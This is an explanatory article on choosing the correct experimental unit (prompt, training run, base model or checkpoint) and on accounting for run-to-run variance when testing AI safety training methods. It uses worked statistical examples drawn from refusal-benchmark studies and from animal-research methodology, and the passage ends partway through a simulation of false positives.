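# The unit of randomisation and training-run variance in experiments on AI safety methods

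## What is randomised and what is measured when a safety method is tested on a language model?

The unit of randomisation, or experimental unit, is the smallest thing that could independently have received a different treatment. In a drug trial it is usually one patient. In research on AI safety the treatments are often training methods, such as those meant to make a language model refuse dangerous requests or keep it from deceiving its users. Researchers test such a method by training some models with it and some without it, then comparing how the two groups answer a fixed list of questions. The usual experiment has few models and many questions. If five models each answer 440 questions, there are 2,200 answers, and a reader judging the strength of the evidence has to decide whether the sample size is 5, 440 or 2,200. The decision matters because training involves chance, so repeats of the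 same training procedure produce models that differ measurably in how safely they behave. The variance of their true scores across such repeats is the run-to-run variance.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and seeds

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that starts from the pretrained weights and uses a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. For each small batch of examples, the training program calculates which way to move each weight to make the good answers more probable, then moves the weights slightly. The model that a fine-tuning run starts from is called its base model, even if that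 model has already been fine-tuned. Many safety methods act during fine-tuning, for example by mixing refusals of harmful requests into the examples.

Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so many experiments train a low-rank adapter instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the base model's weights frozen and learning a small correction to some of them. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted layer computes

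*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is small. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and *r* = 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers in place of nearly 17 million. *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, an arrangement that Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, describe as the default in the widely used PEFT software package. The product *BA* is then zero, so every run begins as an exact copy of the base model, whatever the random draw. The draw matters from the first update on. While *B* is zero, *A* gets no correction at all, and the correction to *B* depends on *Ax*. Two runs with different random *A* therefore start from the same behaviour and leave it in different directions.

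A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The generator is an ordinary formula, so the same seed always gives the same sequence of "random" numbers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes a seed's effect on a fine-tuned model mainly to the order of the training batches and the initial values of the trained parameters. Many programs also use the seed for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. What a seed controls differs between experiments, so a report of three seeds doesn't by itself show what varied between the runs. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling, so all three runs went through the training examples in the same order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses one seed for initialisation and another for data order.

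A recipe is everything a researcher deliberately fixes about training apart from the seed: the base model, data, method and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each weight update). A training run is one execution of a recipe from start to finish, and it produces one model.

### One experiment, step by step

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals, and how much the result varies across repeats. They did not test a safety method, and they used versions of their datasets without safety-related questions, but a small change would make their experiment a complete example of such a test. A researcher could test whether adding examples of refusals to the harmless data protects the model. The experiment would then compare two treatments, called arms: fine-tuning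 on the plain data, and fine-tuning on the same data plus refusals.

The researcher first picks a base model. Fraser and colleagues used two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3. Chance has already affected each model, because it comes from a single pretraining run with its own random starting weights and data order. Someone who downloads one finished model cannot vary either. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) were able to vary the pretraining run in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* because they used a public collection with three runs for each of 25 data recipes.

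The choice of training data is another source of chance. One of the two datasets in the experiment, Dolly, has 14,624 pairs of instructions and responses. Fraser and colleagues cut the other, Alpaca, to the same size by taking a random subset, and another draw would have given different examples. The adapted experiment adds one more draw, to choose which refusals go into the second arm. A researcher can isolate the remaining sources of chance by holding the data fixed. The repeat runs in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) used the same training examples, so only the adapter's initial weights, the data order, dropout and the state of the random generator could differ.

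Fine-tuning also introduces chance. Fraser and colleagues trained low-rank adapters in batches of 64 examples for five epochs (passes through the data), or roughly 1,140 updates. The seed determines both the initial adapter weights and the data order, but two runs with the same seed can still differ because of the hardware. A graphics processor rounds the result of each addition, so a long sum can depend slightly on the order of its terms, and parallel hardware may not keep that order the same between runs. Each difference is tiny, but it affects every later update. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) therefore guarantees that the same seeds will reproduce its data and splits exactly, but does not guarantee this for every trained weight. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, isolates the hardware effect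 with 24 retrainings that share the same initialisation, data order and training noise, so they can differ only through the arithmetic of several processors working together.

During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular moments of a run. Fraser and colleagues saved one after each epoch and repeated every run five times with different seeds, so their 150 fine-tuned checkpoints come from 30 runs. Within a run, the checkpoint after the fourth epoch is the checkpoint after the third trained for one more pass through the data, so any chance effects of initialisation or early data order that shaped the third also influence the fourth.

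Fraser and colleagues tested every model on the same 440 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with ten unsafe instructions in each of 44 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and unqualified medical advice. These prompts are also a sample, drawn when the benchmark was built. Its builders could have written other instructions, on which the models might have done better or worse.

A language model produces its response to a prompt one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it draws at random, and less probable tokens become more likely to be picked as the temperature rises. Fraser and colleagues used temperatures of 0 and 0.7. They print two answers that the same model gave at 0.7 to one hateful request about Asian students. In the first it rebuked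 the user and refused, and in the second it produced xenophobic abuse. Chang and colleagues collected 20 responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and recorded the share that were not refusals. Even temperature 0 does not quite guarantee repeatable answers, at least from a shared server. A Thinking Machines Lab paper, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes most of the remaining variation to server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together and so changes the arithmetic.

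The last step is to decide whether each response was a refusal. When there are thousands of responses, a second language model, called a judge, usually labels them. The judge in this experiment was a Mistral model that SORRY-Bench's builders had fine-tuned on 2,640 hand-labelled examples. Its agreement with human labels was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Fraser and colleagues ran the judge at temperature 0, which removes sampling noise from the labels but does not correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge mistakes a certain evasive style for compliance, it will do so for every model that has that style, and collecting more responses will not average the error away. Human labels are also imperfect. When two members of Chang's team independently labelled 1,200 responses from the team's own models, their agreement had a kappa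 of only 0.65.

The score of a model is then the share of prompts whose request it fulfilled. For one base model and one dataset, each arm of the adapted experiment holds the following, if the researcher keeps Fraser and colleagues' numbers:

| What one could count in one arm | How many |
|---|---|
| Base models | 1 |
| Training runs, each with its own seed | 5 |
| Checkpoints, five per run | 25 |
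| Prompts | 440 |
| Responses from the five final checkpoints, one per prompt | 2,200 |
| The same with 20 responses per prompt, as in Chang and colleagues | 44,000 |

### The mouse and its cells

Laboratory biology has long worked with nested data like this, and its terms apply here. Reynolds (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, distinguishes the experimental unit, which can independently receive a treatment, from the observational unit, on which a researcher takes a single measurement. In the experiment above, the observational unit is one response to one prompt.

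In the classic example, a researcher injects one mouse with a drug and measures 50 of its cells. Percie du Sert, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting animal research*, the guidance that accompanies the ARRIVE 2.0 reporting rules for animal studies, count this as a sample of one, because the cells all received the same injection and share the animal's genes, age and diet. The 50 values help show how precise the measurement is, and the researcher should average them or use an analysis that accounts for the cells coming from one mouse. Reporting a sample size of 50 would be pseudo-replication, which means counting several measurements of one experimental unit as if they were several units. If the researcher instead removes the cells first and allocates each one at random to the drug or a control, the cell may well be the experimental unit. The experimental unit therefore depends on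 how the treatment reached the cells.

Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, summarise the rule as "sample size is where you randomise" and add two conditions beyond random allocation. The researcher must apply the treatment separately to each unit, and the units must not influence one another. They illustrate the first condition with a drug given in drinking water. If someone accidentally doubles the dose in a bottle, every animal in that cage gets the double dose, whereas a mistake with one syringe affects one animal. Animals in a cage also influence each other's behaviour and gut bacteria, which is a reason to count cages rather than individual animals.

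The term pseudo-replication comes from ecology, where Hurlbert introduced it in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984) with an example about maple leaves. Suppose an ecologist wants to know whether leaves rot faster at a depth of one metre than at ten. She sinks eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, and a month later finds a statistically significant difference. Hurlbert argues that the two spots really do differ, but that two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, and she can't tell because she sampled only one spot at each depth. He formally defines pseudo-replication as testing for a treatment effect with an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis. In this example, the ecologist judges the effect of depth against the variation between neighbouring bags, when she should use the variation between places. Hurlbert found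 the error in 27% of 176 experimental studies in ecology, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics. Lazic and colleagues later examined 200 animal studies from 2011 to 2016 and found pseudo-replication in 46%, with another 32% too vague to classify.

### Why an independent repeat is needed

With one treated and one untreated mouse, the observed difference has three parts: the effect of the drug, the difference these two mice would have shown anyway, and measurement error. Measuring more cells reduces only the measurement error. No analysis can separate the other two parts, because the data don't show how much two mice on the same treatment differ. Adding a second treated mouse gives some indication of this. Statisticians call applying a treatment to several experimental units replication. It averages out the peculiarities of individual units, and it shows how much units treated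 alike vary, which is the basis for judging the difference between arms. Hurlbert takes this second purpose from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who held that only replication could serve it.

Random assignment keeps the arms from differing systematically in anything but the treatment. It also gives the significance test its meaning, because a p-value compares the result with what other random allocations would have produced if the treatment did nothing. Hurlbert describes an experimenter who lines up eight tanks of plankton on a bench and puts the insecticide DDT into the four on the left. Somebody leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde at one end for an afternoon, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that DDT stimulates photosynthesis. Having four tanks in each arm did not prevent the error, because the tanks in each arm stood together and one accident could affect them all.

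Unlike a mouse, a fine-tuning run does not exist before it is assigned to an arm, so there is no stock of runs to shuffle into groups. A researcher can still randomise which seeds, machines and days go to each arm. If all the runs with the safety method happen on one cluster after a software update, and all the runs without it happen on another cluster before the update, any difference between the arms could be due to the cluster or the update rather than the method. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for students of computing, likewise recommends that measurements on real hardware be made by shuffling the order of the trials, or by running both treatments under each set of conditions and comparing them in pairs.

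Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, disputes Hurlbert's diagnosis, arguing that the worry rests on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and statistical independence. Hurlbert himself, replying to another critic twenty years after his paper, pointed out that some kinds of experiment without replicated treatments allow valid tests of a treatment effect. Lazic and colleagues describe a case in which a researcher records one neuron in one monkey while showing it 100 pictures of happy or sad monkeys in random order. Each showing is a separately randomised treatment, so the sample size is 100 and the test is valid, but only for that neuron in that monkey. A claim about monkeys in general would require testing more monkeys. Likewise, the right unit in a fine-tuning experiment depends on whether the claim concerns one finished model or the method that produced it.

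## Should the unit be the prompt, the seed, the training run or the checkpoint?

Two tests identify the unit. The first is to ask what the researcher independently assigned to a treatment. If she fine-tuned ten models, five with a safety method and five without, she made ten assignments, however many prompts each model then answered. The second is to ask what population the claim is about. A claim that the method raises refusal rates is about models nobody has trained yet, so the evidence has to come from a sample of models trained with the method. If the claim is that one existing model refuses more often than another across all the requests they might receive, the researcher needs a sample of requests.

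Krishnamachari places the unit at the level where the experimental conditions are independently redrawn. In his example, someone simulates a million data packets crossing a network under one seed and one network layout, and reports a sample size of a million. The correct sample size is one, because the conditions were drawn once.

The two tests sometimes give different answers. For example, a researcher may have assigned treatments to prompts but want to draw a conclusion about training methods. She then has to narrow her conclusion or run a different experiment, because no analysis of the existing data will support the broader one.

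### Prompts and conversations

The prompt is the right unit when the treatment acts on each prompt separately. Examples are a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) and an output filter (a program that inspects each response before the user sees it). A researcher can randomly decide for each prompt whether to include the system prompt, or collect answers with and without it and compare them in pairs. The model stays the same, so the number of prompts is the sample size for a claim about that model.

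Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 how often the word "mango" appeared in a random list of mangos and peaches. They ran 500 trials per condition, each with a new list. With 20 items in the list, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 76.2% when they moved the list to the start of the prompt and the question to the end. The correct sample size for each wording is 500, and chance in the choice of lists can't explain a 28-point gap.

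The usual formula gives the 48.2% a margin of error of about 4.4 points, but Ball and colleagues point out that this is only a lower limit if anything besides the choice of list matters. Other things did matter. For example, replacing the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy to 29.6%. Testing many prompts can therefore support a claim about one exact system prompt, but a claim that "telling a model to be careful" makes it safer covers a whole category of instructions. Wells (1999) calls testing several instances of a category "stimulus sampling" and considers it necessary whenever the instances might differ. The unit for the broader claim is the wording. Each wording also needs several responses because, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) explains, an analyst with only one response per wording cannot separate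 the effect of the wording from random variation in sampling.

Some treatments apply to a whole conversation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) makes the session the experimental unit in an example of this kind. Suppose a system prompt opens a conversation and the model then answers 20 questions in a row. The model reads its earlier answers before writing each new one, so the answers influence one another, as animals sharing a cage do, and together they count as one unit. Asking the same questions in 20 separate conversations would give 20 units.

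Prompts are also the right unit when the claim compares finished models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an unseen, infinitely large population of questions. If a model answers *n* independent questions once each, the variance of its average score is

(Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]) / *n*,

where *x* is the model's long-run average score on a question, Var(*x*) is how much that average differs between questions, and E[*σ*²] is the typical variance between repeated answers to the same question. Collecting *K* answers per question divides E[*σ*²] by *K* but leaves Var(*x*) alone. In Miller's worked example, where average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, unlimited repeat answers would remove two thirds of the variance. Only more questions can reduce the rest.

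Even here the prompt can be too small a unit. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error (the typical error of an average) about three times as large. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts but only 44 categories of harm, so a claim about kinds of harm that the benchmark leaves out is based on a sample of 44.

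Neither term in Miller's formula represents variation between training runs, which is correct for two given models. But Miller also recommends his methods for testing hypotheses about competing hyperparameters. If those are training settings, and the researcher has tried each in only one run, the formula leaves out the random variation from training.

### Training runs and their seeds

For a claim that a training method works, the unit is the training run. The researcher applies the method once per run, and every response from the resulting model carries both the effect of the method and the luck of that run. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the effect of changing a recipe as

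*τ* = E[*y*(*a*) | *ψ*] − E[*y*(∅) | *ψ*],

where *ψ* is the recipe, *a* is the change, ∅ means no change, *y* is the outcome, such as a refusal rate, and E is the average over repeated runs. They count the random seeds as part of the recipe, so their average covers only variation that a researcher cannot control. That is too narrow for most claims about a safety method, because nobody recommends a method for use with seed 42 only. If the recipe leaves the seeds out, the average covers them as well. With one run per arm, a researcher has one draw from each of the two distributions whose averages she wants to compare.

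A seed is a label for a training run, and the researcher applies the treatment to the model trained in that run. If both arms use seeds 1 to 5, the experiment has ten runs, which the shared seeds at most group into five pairs. Pairing makes the comparison more precise only if runs with the same seed have similar results. This is doubtful when the arms use different data, and even two identical runs with the same seed can diverge.

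Krishnamachari calls the seed the typical unit in simulation studies, which works because a new seed redraws the workload and the noise. In fine-tuning, a new seed redraws only the random choices that the program ties to it. If five runs use the same random subset of a dataset, they are a sample only of the runs possible on that subset. Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, advise training with several initialisations to get enough runs for statistical tests. They also pass on a recommendation to vary as many sources of randomness as possible, including the order of the data and how it is split. Sampling a response also uses a random generator, so a paper that reports five seeds may have done only one training run and sampled that model's answers five times.

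In some experiments, a single training run contains many units. König and colleagues describe studies of memorisation that treat each document as a unit and its inclusion in the training data as the treatment. The researcher then compares how well the model predicts documents it trained on with how well it predicts others. In principle, a safety experiment could make 200 independent assignments this way. A researcher could list 200 harmful topics, choose 100 at random, train one model on refusals for those, and test whether it refuses them more often than the other 100.

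König and colleagues identify interference as a central weakness of such designs, since all the units share the same weights and training on one can change the outcome for another. This is a particular problem for safety methods, which are usually meant to make refusals spread beyond the training examples. If refusals do spread, the untreated topics improve too and the measured difference shrinks, so a method that generalised perfectly would appear to have no effect.

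### Base models and whole pipelines

Five runs per arm on Llama-3.2-1B support a claim only about that model. To claim that a method works for language models in general, a researcher has to run both arms on several base models. Each base model contributes one estimate of the effect, so the sample size for the general claim is the number of base models. Fraser and colleagues trained 30 models from only two base models, so their sample size for a general claim is two. König and colleagues write that the effect of a change in training can differ a good deal between model families, and that an average across families can hide this.

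Researchers choose base models that are public and small enough to train, and these come from a few developers, so they are not a random sample. Three sizes of one model family may share much of their training data, and developers sometimes train the smaller models to imitate the larger. Counting them as three independent units would be the same mistake as counting cells from one mouse as independent. A claim about models in general therefore usually also needs an argument that the tested models resemble the rest.

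The unit is harder to identify when a safety method produces its own training data. For example, a model might write several answers to each harmful request, a judge might discard the bad ones, and the researcher might then fine-tune on the rest. In other methods, she first trains a reward model to score answers based on human preferences, then uses those scores to train the language model. Every step is part of the treatment, and each introduces chance variation. If she generates one dataset and trains five models on it, an unlucky dataset affects all five, so the five models are not independent replicates. The unit is one run of the whole pipeline, from the first generated example to the final weights.

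Repeating only the last step gives a less precise average than repeating the whole procedure. Let *σ*<sub>G</sub>² be the variance from generating a new dataset, and *σ*<sub>R</sub>² the variance between runs on the same dataset. The average score of *n* runs on one dataset has variance *σ*<sub>G</sub>² + *σ*<sub>R</sub>²/*n*, whereas the average of *n* complete repeats has variance (*σ*<sub>G</sub>² + *σ*<sub>R</sub>²)/*n*. Suppose the standard deviations are 3 points between datasets and 4 points between runs, and *n* is 5. The standard error is then about 3.5 points with one shared dataset and 2.2 points with five datasets. A researcher who uses one shared dataset is also likely to underestimate the standard error, because the five scores don't reflect the variation between datasets. Dividing their standard deviation of about 4 points by √5 gives 1.8, about half the true figure.

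Whether researchers need to generate more than one dataset depends on their claim. If they publish the dataset and recommend that others train on it, the dataset is a fixed part of the method, and repeat runs on it are enough. If they recommend the procedure for generating such data, others will generate different data, so the researchers need to run their experiment on different generated datasets too.

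### Checkpoints as repeated measures

Checkpoints from the same run are repeated measures of one unit, like weekly blood pressure readings from one patient. A researcher cannot assign them to treatments independently, so the 150 checkpoints in Fraser and colleagues' experiment count as 30 units.

A simple model shows what extra checkpoints add. Write the true score of run *r* at time *t* as

*y*<sub>rt</sub> = *m*<sub>t</sub> + *a*<sub>r</sub> + *e*<sub>rt</sub>,

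where *m*<sub>t</sub> is the average across all possible runs at that time, *a*<sub>r</sub> is how far this run lies above or below that average throughout, and *e*<sub>rt</sub> is the remaining fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging *k* checkpoints leaves a variance of *σ*<sub>R</sub>² + *σ*<sub>W</sub>²/*k*, where *σ*<sub>R</sub>² is the variance of *a*<sub>r</sub> and *σ*<sub>W</sub>² that of the fluctuations. With standard deviations of 4 points between runs and 2 points within them, one checkpoint from one run has a typical error of 4.5 points. Averaging five checkpoints lowers this to 4.1, and a thousand would not bring it below 4. Averaging one checkpoint from each of five runs lowers it to 2.0.

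Repeated measures are valuable when the question is about change over time. A researcher can test whether safety declines between the first and fifth epochs by subtracting one score from the other within each run. The subtraction removes *a*<sub>r</sub>, so the comparison can be quite precise, and its sample size is the number of runs. She can also reduce each run's curve to a single number, such as the step at which the refusal rate first falls below one half, and compare those numbers between arms. The curve itself can correct a false impression left by one checkpoint. Misalignment sometimes appears only late in training, so a researcher who compares arms at a fixed step could mistake a method that delays it for one that prevents it.

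A checkpoint can also be the starting point for a new experiment. If a researcher starts ten runs from one checkpoint, five in each arm, the experiment has ten units and the checkpoint serves as the base model. The conclusions apply to training that continues from that checkpoint.

### Reporting the best checkpoint or seed

Saving many checkpoints or trying many seeds creates a temptation to report the best one. The effect on the result follows from elementary probability. Suppose the scores of *k* runs are independent draws from a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from its mean. The highest score is below *x* only if all *k* scores are, which has probability Φ(*x*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single score is below *x*. Differentiating gives the distribution of the highest score, and its expected value is

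E[max] = ∫ *x* · *k* · *φ*(*x*) · Φ(*x*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> d*x*,

where *φ* is the normal density and the integral covers all values of *x*. For two draws this is 0.56 standard deviations, for five it is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54.

Suppose a safety method has no effect, so runs with or without it refuse 80% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. A researcher who trains five models with the method and reports the best can expect a score of about 84.7%, or about 86.2% with ten models. Compared with an ordinary baseline run, the method appears to add 4.7 or 6.2 points. Choosing the best of five in both arms removes this advantage if the two arms vary equally. If the standard deviation is 6 points with the method and 2 without it, the method still appears to add 4.7 points, because the more variable arm has the higher expected maximum.

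Picking the best checkpoint from one run inflates the result less, because the checkpoints' scores are correlated. If every pair of scores has correlation *ρ* and no checkpoint is better on average than any other, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of five checkpoints scores 0.58 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.3 points in the example.

Ulmer and colleagues warn that data used for making modelling decisions can no longer serve as test data. A model should therefore be chosen on one set of prompts and scored on another, but that score will still overstate how well the training recipe does on average. Suppose true scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best-scoring of five runs will appear to be about 4.2 points above average. On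 new prompts its expected advantage is 2.9 points, because the other 1.3 came from lucky measurement. The 2.9 points are a real advantage, but they apply only to that model, and someone else who follows the recipe once can expect an average result.

Selection can be part of a method. If a method trains five models and keeps the one that scores best on a validation set, the unit is a batch of five runs, and six batches give a sample size of six, even though they require 30 runs. For a fair comparison, the baseline should also get five attempts per batch.

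### Prompts as a second random factor

Even a claim about a training method depends on the prompts, because they too are a sample. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the same problem with words, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. He used an example from Edmund Coleman that Ball and colleagues retell. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people, and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another picks different words and finds that people spell the verbs significantly better. Each result may hold up with new participants who see the same words, but neither experimenter has learned anything about nouns and verbs in general.

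In statistical terms, both experimenters treated a random factor as fixed. A factor is random if its levels (here the individual words) are a sample from a larger population that the claim is meant to cover, and fixed if the claim concerns only the levels in the experiment. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that language materials generally have to be a sample, because there are far too many possible sentences to list. The same is true of harmful requests. Wolsiefer, writing about psychological tests, points out that if an analysis ignores the variation between stimuli, its results generalise only to new participants who see exactly the same stimuli.

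A fine-tuning experiment has two random factors, runs and prompts, which are crossed because every run is tested on every prompt. Runs are nested in arms because each run belongs to only one arm, while prompts are crossed with arms because both arms use the same prompts. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) includes this among the standard designs for psychology, with participants in place of runs and targets in place of prompts.

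With *n* runs in each arm and *q* prompts, the variance of the difference between the two arms' average scores is

2*σ*<sub>R</sub>²/*n* + *σ*<sub>P</sub>²/*q* + 2*σ*<sub>E</sub>²/(*nq*).

Here *σ*<sub>R</sub>² is the variance between runs in the same arm, and *σ*<sub>P</sub>² measures how much the method's effect varies from prompt to prompt. The last term contains everything specific to one run's answer to one prompt, including sampling noise. The general difficulty of the prompts cancels because both arms answer the same ones. Adding prompts shrinks the second and third terms but not the first.

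A general claim about a method needs enough training runs and enough prompts. Suppose there are five runs per arm and 440 prompts, and the standard deviations are 4 points between runs, 30 points for the method's effect on different prompts, and 30 points for the remaining variation. The standard error of the difference between arms is then 3.0 points. Using ten times as many prompts reduces it to 2.6, while doubling the runs to ten per arm, with the original 440 prompts, reduces it to 2.4. Even with unlimited runs, the 440 prompts would leave a standard error of 1.4 points.

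Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that tests allowing for variation only between subjects, or only between items, sometimes produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Judd, Westfall and Kenny later showed large biases of this kind in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), and proposed models that include both kinds of variation.

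AI safety experiments typically have hundreds of prompts but only a handful of runs, whereas psychology experiments tend to be short of stimuli. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one field whose studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets, and they observe that researchers tend to expect that adding participants will make up for having few targets. Two of their rules of thumb favour adding runs in safety experiments: other things being equal, it is better to enlarge the smaller sample, and better to enlarge the factor nested in the treatment.

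### If a developer deploys only one model

A developer might object that variation between training runs doesn't matter in practice, because users will interact only with the one model the company releases.

The objection is right when the goal is to certify the finished model. The population is then the requests that model will receive, so the developer should test it on as many prompts as possible, chosen to represent what real users and attackers will send. Twenty more training runs would add nothing to the certification. The model tested must also be the one released, because further fine-tuning would produce a different model.

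Recommending a method for the next model requires evidence from several training runs per arm. Suppose a developer trains one model with a new method and one without, and the first refuses significantly more harmful requests in a test with thousands of prompts. The difference between those two models is real, but with one run per arm the developer can't tell whether the method caused it. The next model will come from a new run, which will keep the method's effect but not the chance variation from the old run.

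Run-to-run variance also matters to a developer who must choose a method and can afford only one run. Suppose one method gives an average refusal rate of 85% with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, and another gives 87% with a standard deviation of 6. If the scores are roughly normal and the developer needs at least 80%, the first method will almost never miss the target, while the second will miss it about 12% of the time. Testing before release would catch the bad model, but the developer would then have to pay for another run.

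König and colleagues note that the largest models are now so expensive that their developers can train them only once. Evidence from repeated runs at that scale is therefore missing, but thousands of answers from one model still aren't evidence about a training method.

### From claim to unit

The table applies the two tests to common claims. It assumes that the researcher also assigned the treatment independently to each unit.

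| Claim | Unit | How to enlarge the sample |
|---|---|---|
| This finished model refuses more often than that one | Prompt, or group of related prompts | Add prompts or groups from the population of interest |
| This exact system prompt or filter makes this model safer | Prompt, or conversation if the treatment covers a whole one | Add prompts or separate conversations |
| This kind of instruction makes this model safer | Wording of the instruction | Write more versions and test each on many prompts |
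| This training method makes this base model safer | Training run | Train more models in each arm and test them on enough prompts |
| This method, which generates its own training data, makes this base model safer | Execution of the whole pipeline | Generate new data for every run |
| This training method works across language models | Base model | Run both arms on more base models, preferably unrelated ones |
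| Safety declines as this kind of training continues | Training run, measured at several checkpoints | Train more models and compare checkpoints within each run |
| Training five models and keeping the best gives a safer model | Batch of five runs | Repeat the whole batch, including the selection |

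## What goes wrong when many prompts from one training run are counted as independent?

Suppose a researcher claims that a training method makes models safer, but calculates the standard error as if prompts from the same training run were independent. Her estimate of the average is unaffected, but her standard error is too small because it leaves out the variation between training runs. As a result, her p-values are too small and her confidence intervals too narrow. The mistake is hard to notice because the headline number is the same either way.

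### The variance of an arm's average

Write the score of one response as

*y* = *μ*<sub>a</sub> + *b*<sub>r</sub> + *c*<sub>p</sub> + *e*.

Here *μ*<sub>a</sub> is the average for arm *a* over all possible runs and prompts, *b*<sub>r</sub> is run *r*'s deviation from that average, *c*<sub>p</sub> is the effect of prompt *p* on any model's score, and *e* is the remainder, including sampling noise. If the outcome is a harmful response, *y* is 1 when the model complies and 0 when it refuses. The scores for all responses from one run include the same *b*<sub>r</sub>.

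Now let an arm have *R* runs, each tested on its own *m* prompts. The arm's average then contains *R* separate draws of the run effect and *R* × *m* draws of everything else, so its variance is

*σ*<sub>R</sub>²/*R* + *σ*<sub>W</sub>²/(*Rm*),

where *σ*<sub>R</sub>² is the run-to-run variance and *σ*<sub>W</sub>² is the variance between responses within one run. The number of prompts appears only in the second term. With unlimited prompts the variance is still *σ*<sub>R</sub>²/*R*, and only more runs will reduce it. (The run term is the same if all the runs share one set of prompts.)

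An analyst who counts all *Rm* responses as independent uses (*σ*<sub>R</sub>² + *σ*<sub>W</sub>²)/(*Rm*) instead. Dividing the correct variance by this one gives the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* = *σ*<sub>R</sub>²/(*σ*<sub>R</sub>² + *σ*<sub>W</sub>²).

The intraclass correlation *ρ* is the share of the total variance that lies between runs. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent responses that would have given an equally precise average, and as *m* grows it levels off at *R*/*ρ*.

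Medical researchers use the same formula when they randomise whole hospitals or classrooms. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives typical intraclass correlations of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes, and calculates a design effect of 1.95 for classes of 20 with a correlation of 0.05. Parsons, Teare and Sitch (2018), in *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, point out that the correction is usually under 10% when there are fewer than five observations per cluster and the correlation is below 0.01. In experiments on language models, even a correlation of 0.004 can produce a large design effect, because the formula multiplies the correlation by roughly the number of prompts, and a model may answer thousands.

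The correlation can also be tiny even when the runs differ a lot in practice. A single yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points when the rate is 30%, so run-to-run differences of several points make up a small share of the total variance.

The first term has a floor, so the uncertainty does too, which limits what an experiment with few runs can detect. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* shows that with five clusters per arm, no number of patients gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation if the intraclass correlation is above 0.079. Safety researchers often look for much smaller effects. At a harmful-response rate of 30%, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a change of about 2.3 percentage points. According to *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, even 100 clusters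 per arm are far too few to detect an effect of that size once the correlation exceeds about 0.02.

### A method that does nothing

Suppose a safety method has no effect. Training runs with and without it produce harmful responses to 30% of test prompts on average, and we assume for this example that the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A researcher trains one model per arm, tests each on its own random set of 500 prompts, and compares the two rates with the standard test for proportions at the 5% significance level.

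The test uses a variance of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7/500 for the difference, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points, so any gap above 5.7 points counts as significant. But the difference between the true rates of two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of 4.2 points (3 × √2), and sampling error raises the standard deviation of the observed gap to 5.1. If the run effects are roughly normal, the gap exceeds 5.7 points 27% of the time. With 5,000 prompts per model, the threshold falls to 1.8 points but the standard deviation of the observed gap is still 4.3, so the researcher finds a "significant" effect 68% of the time.

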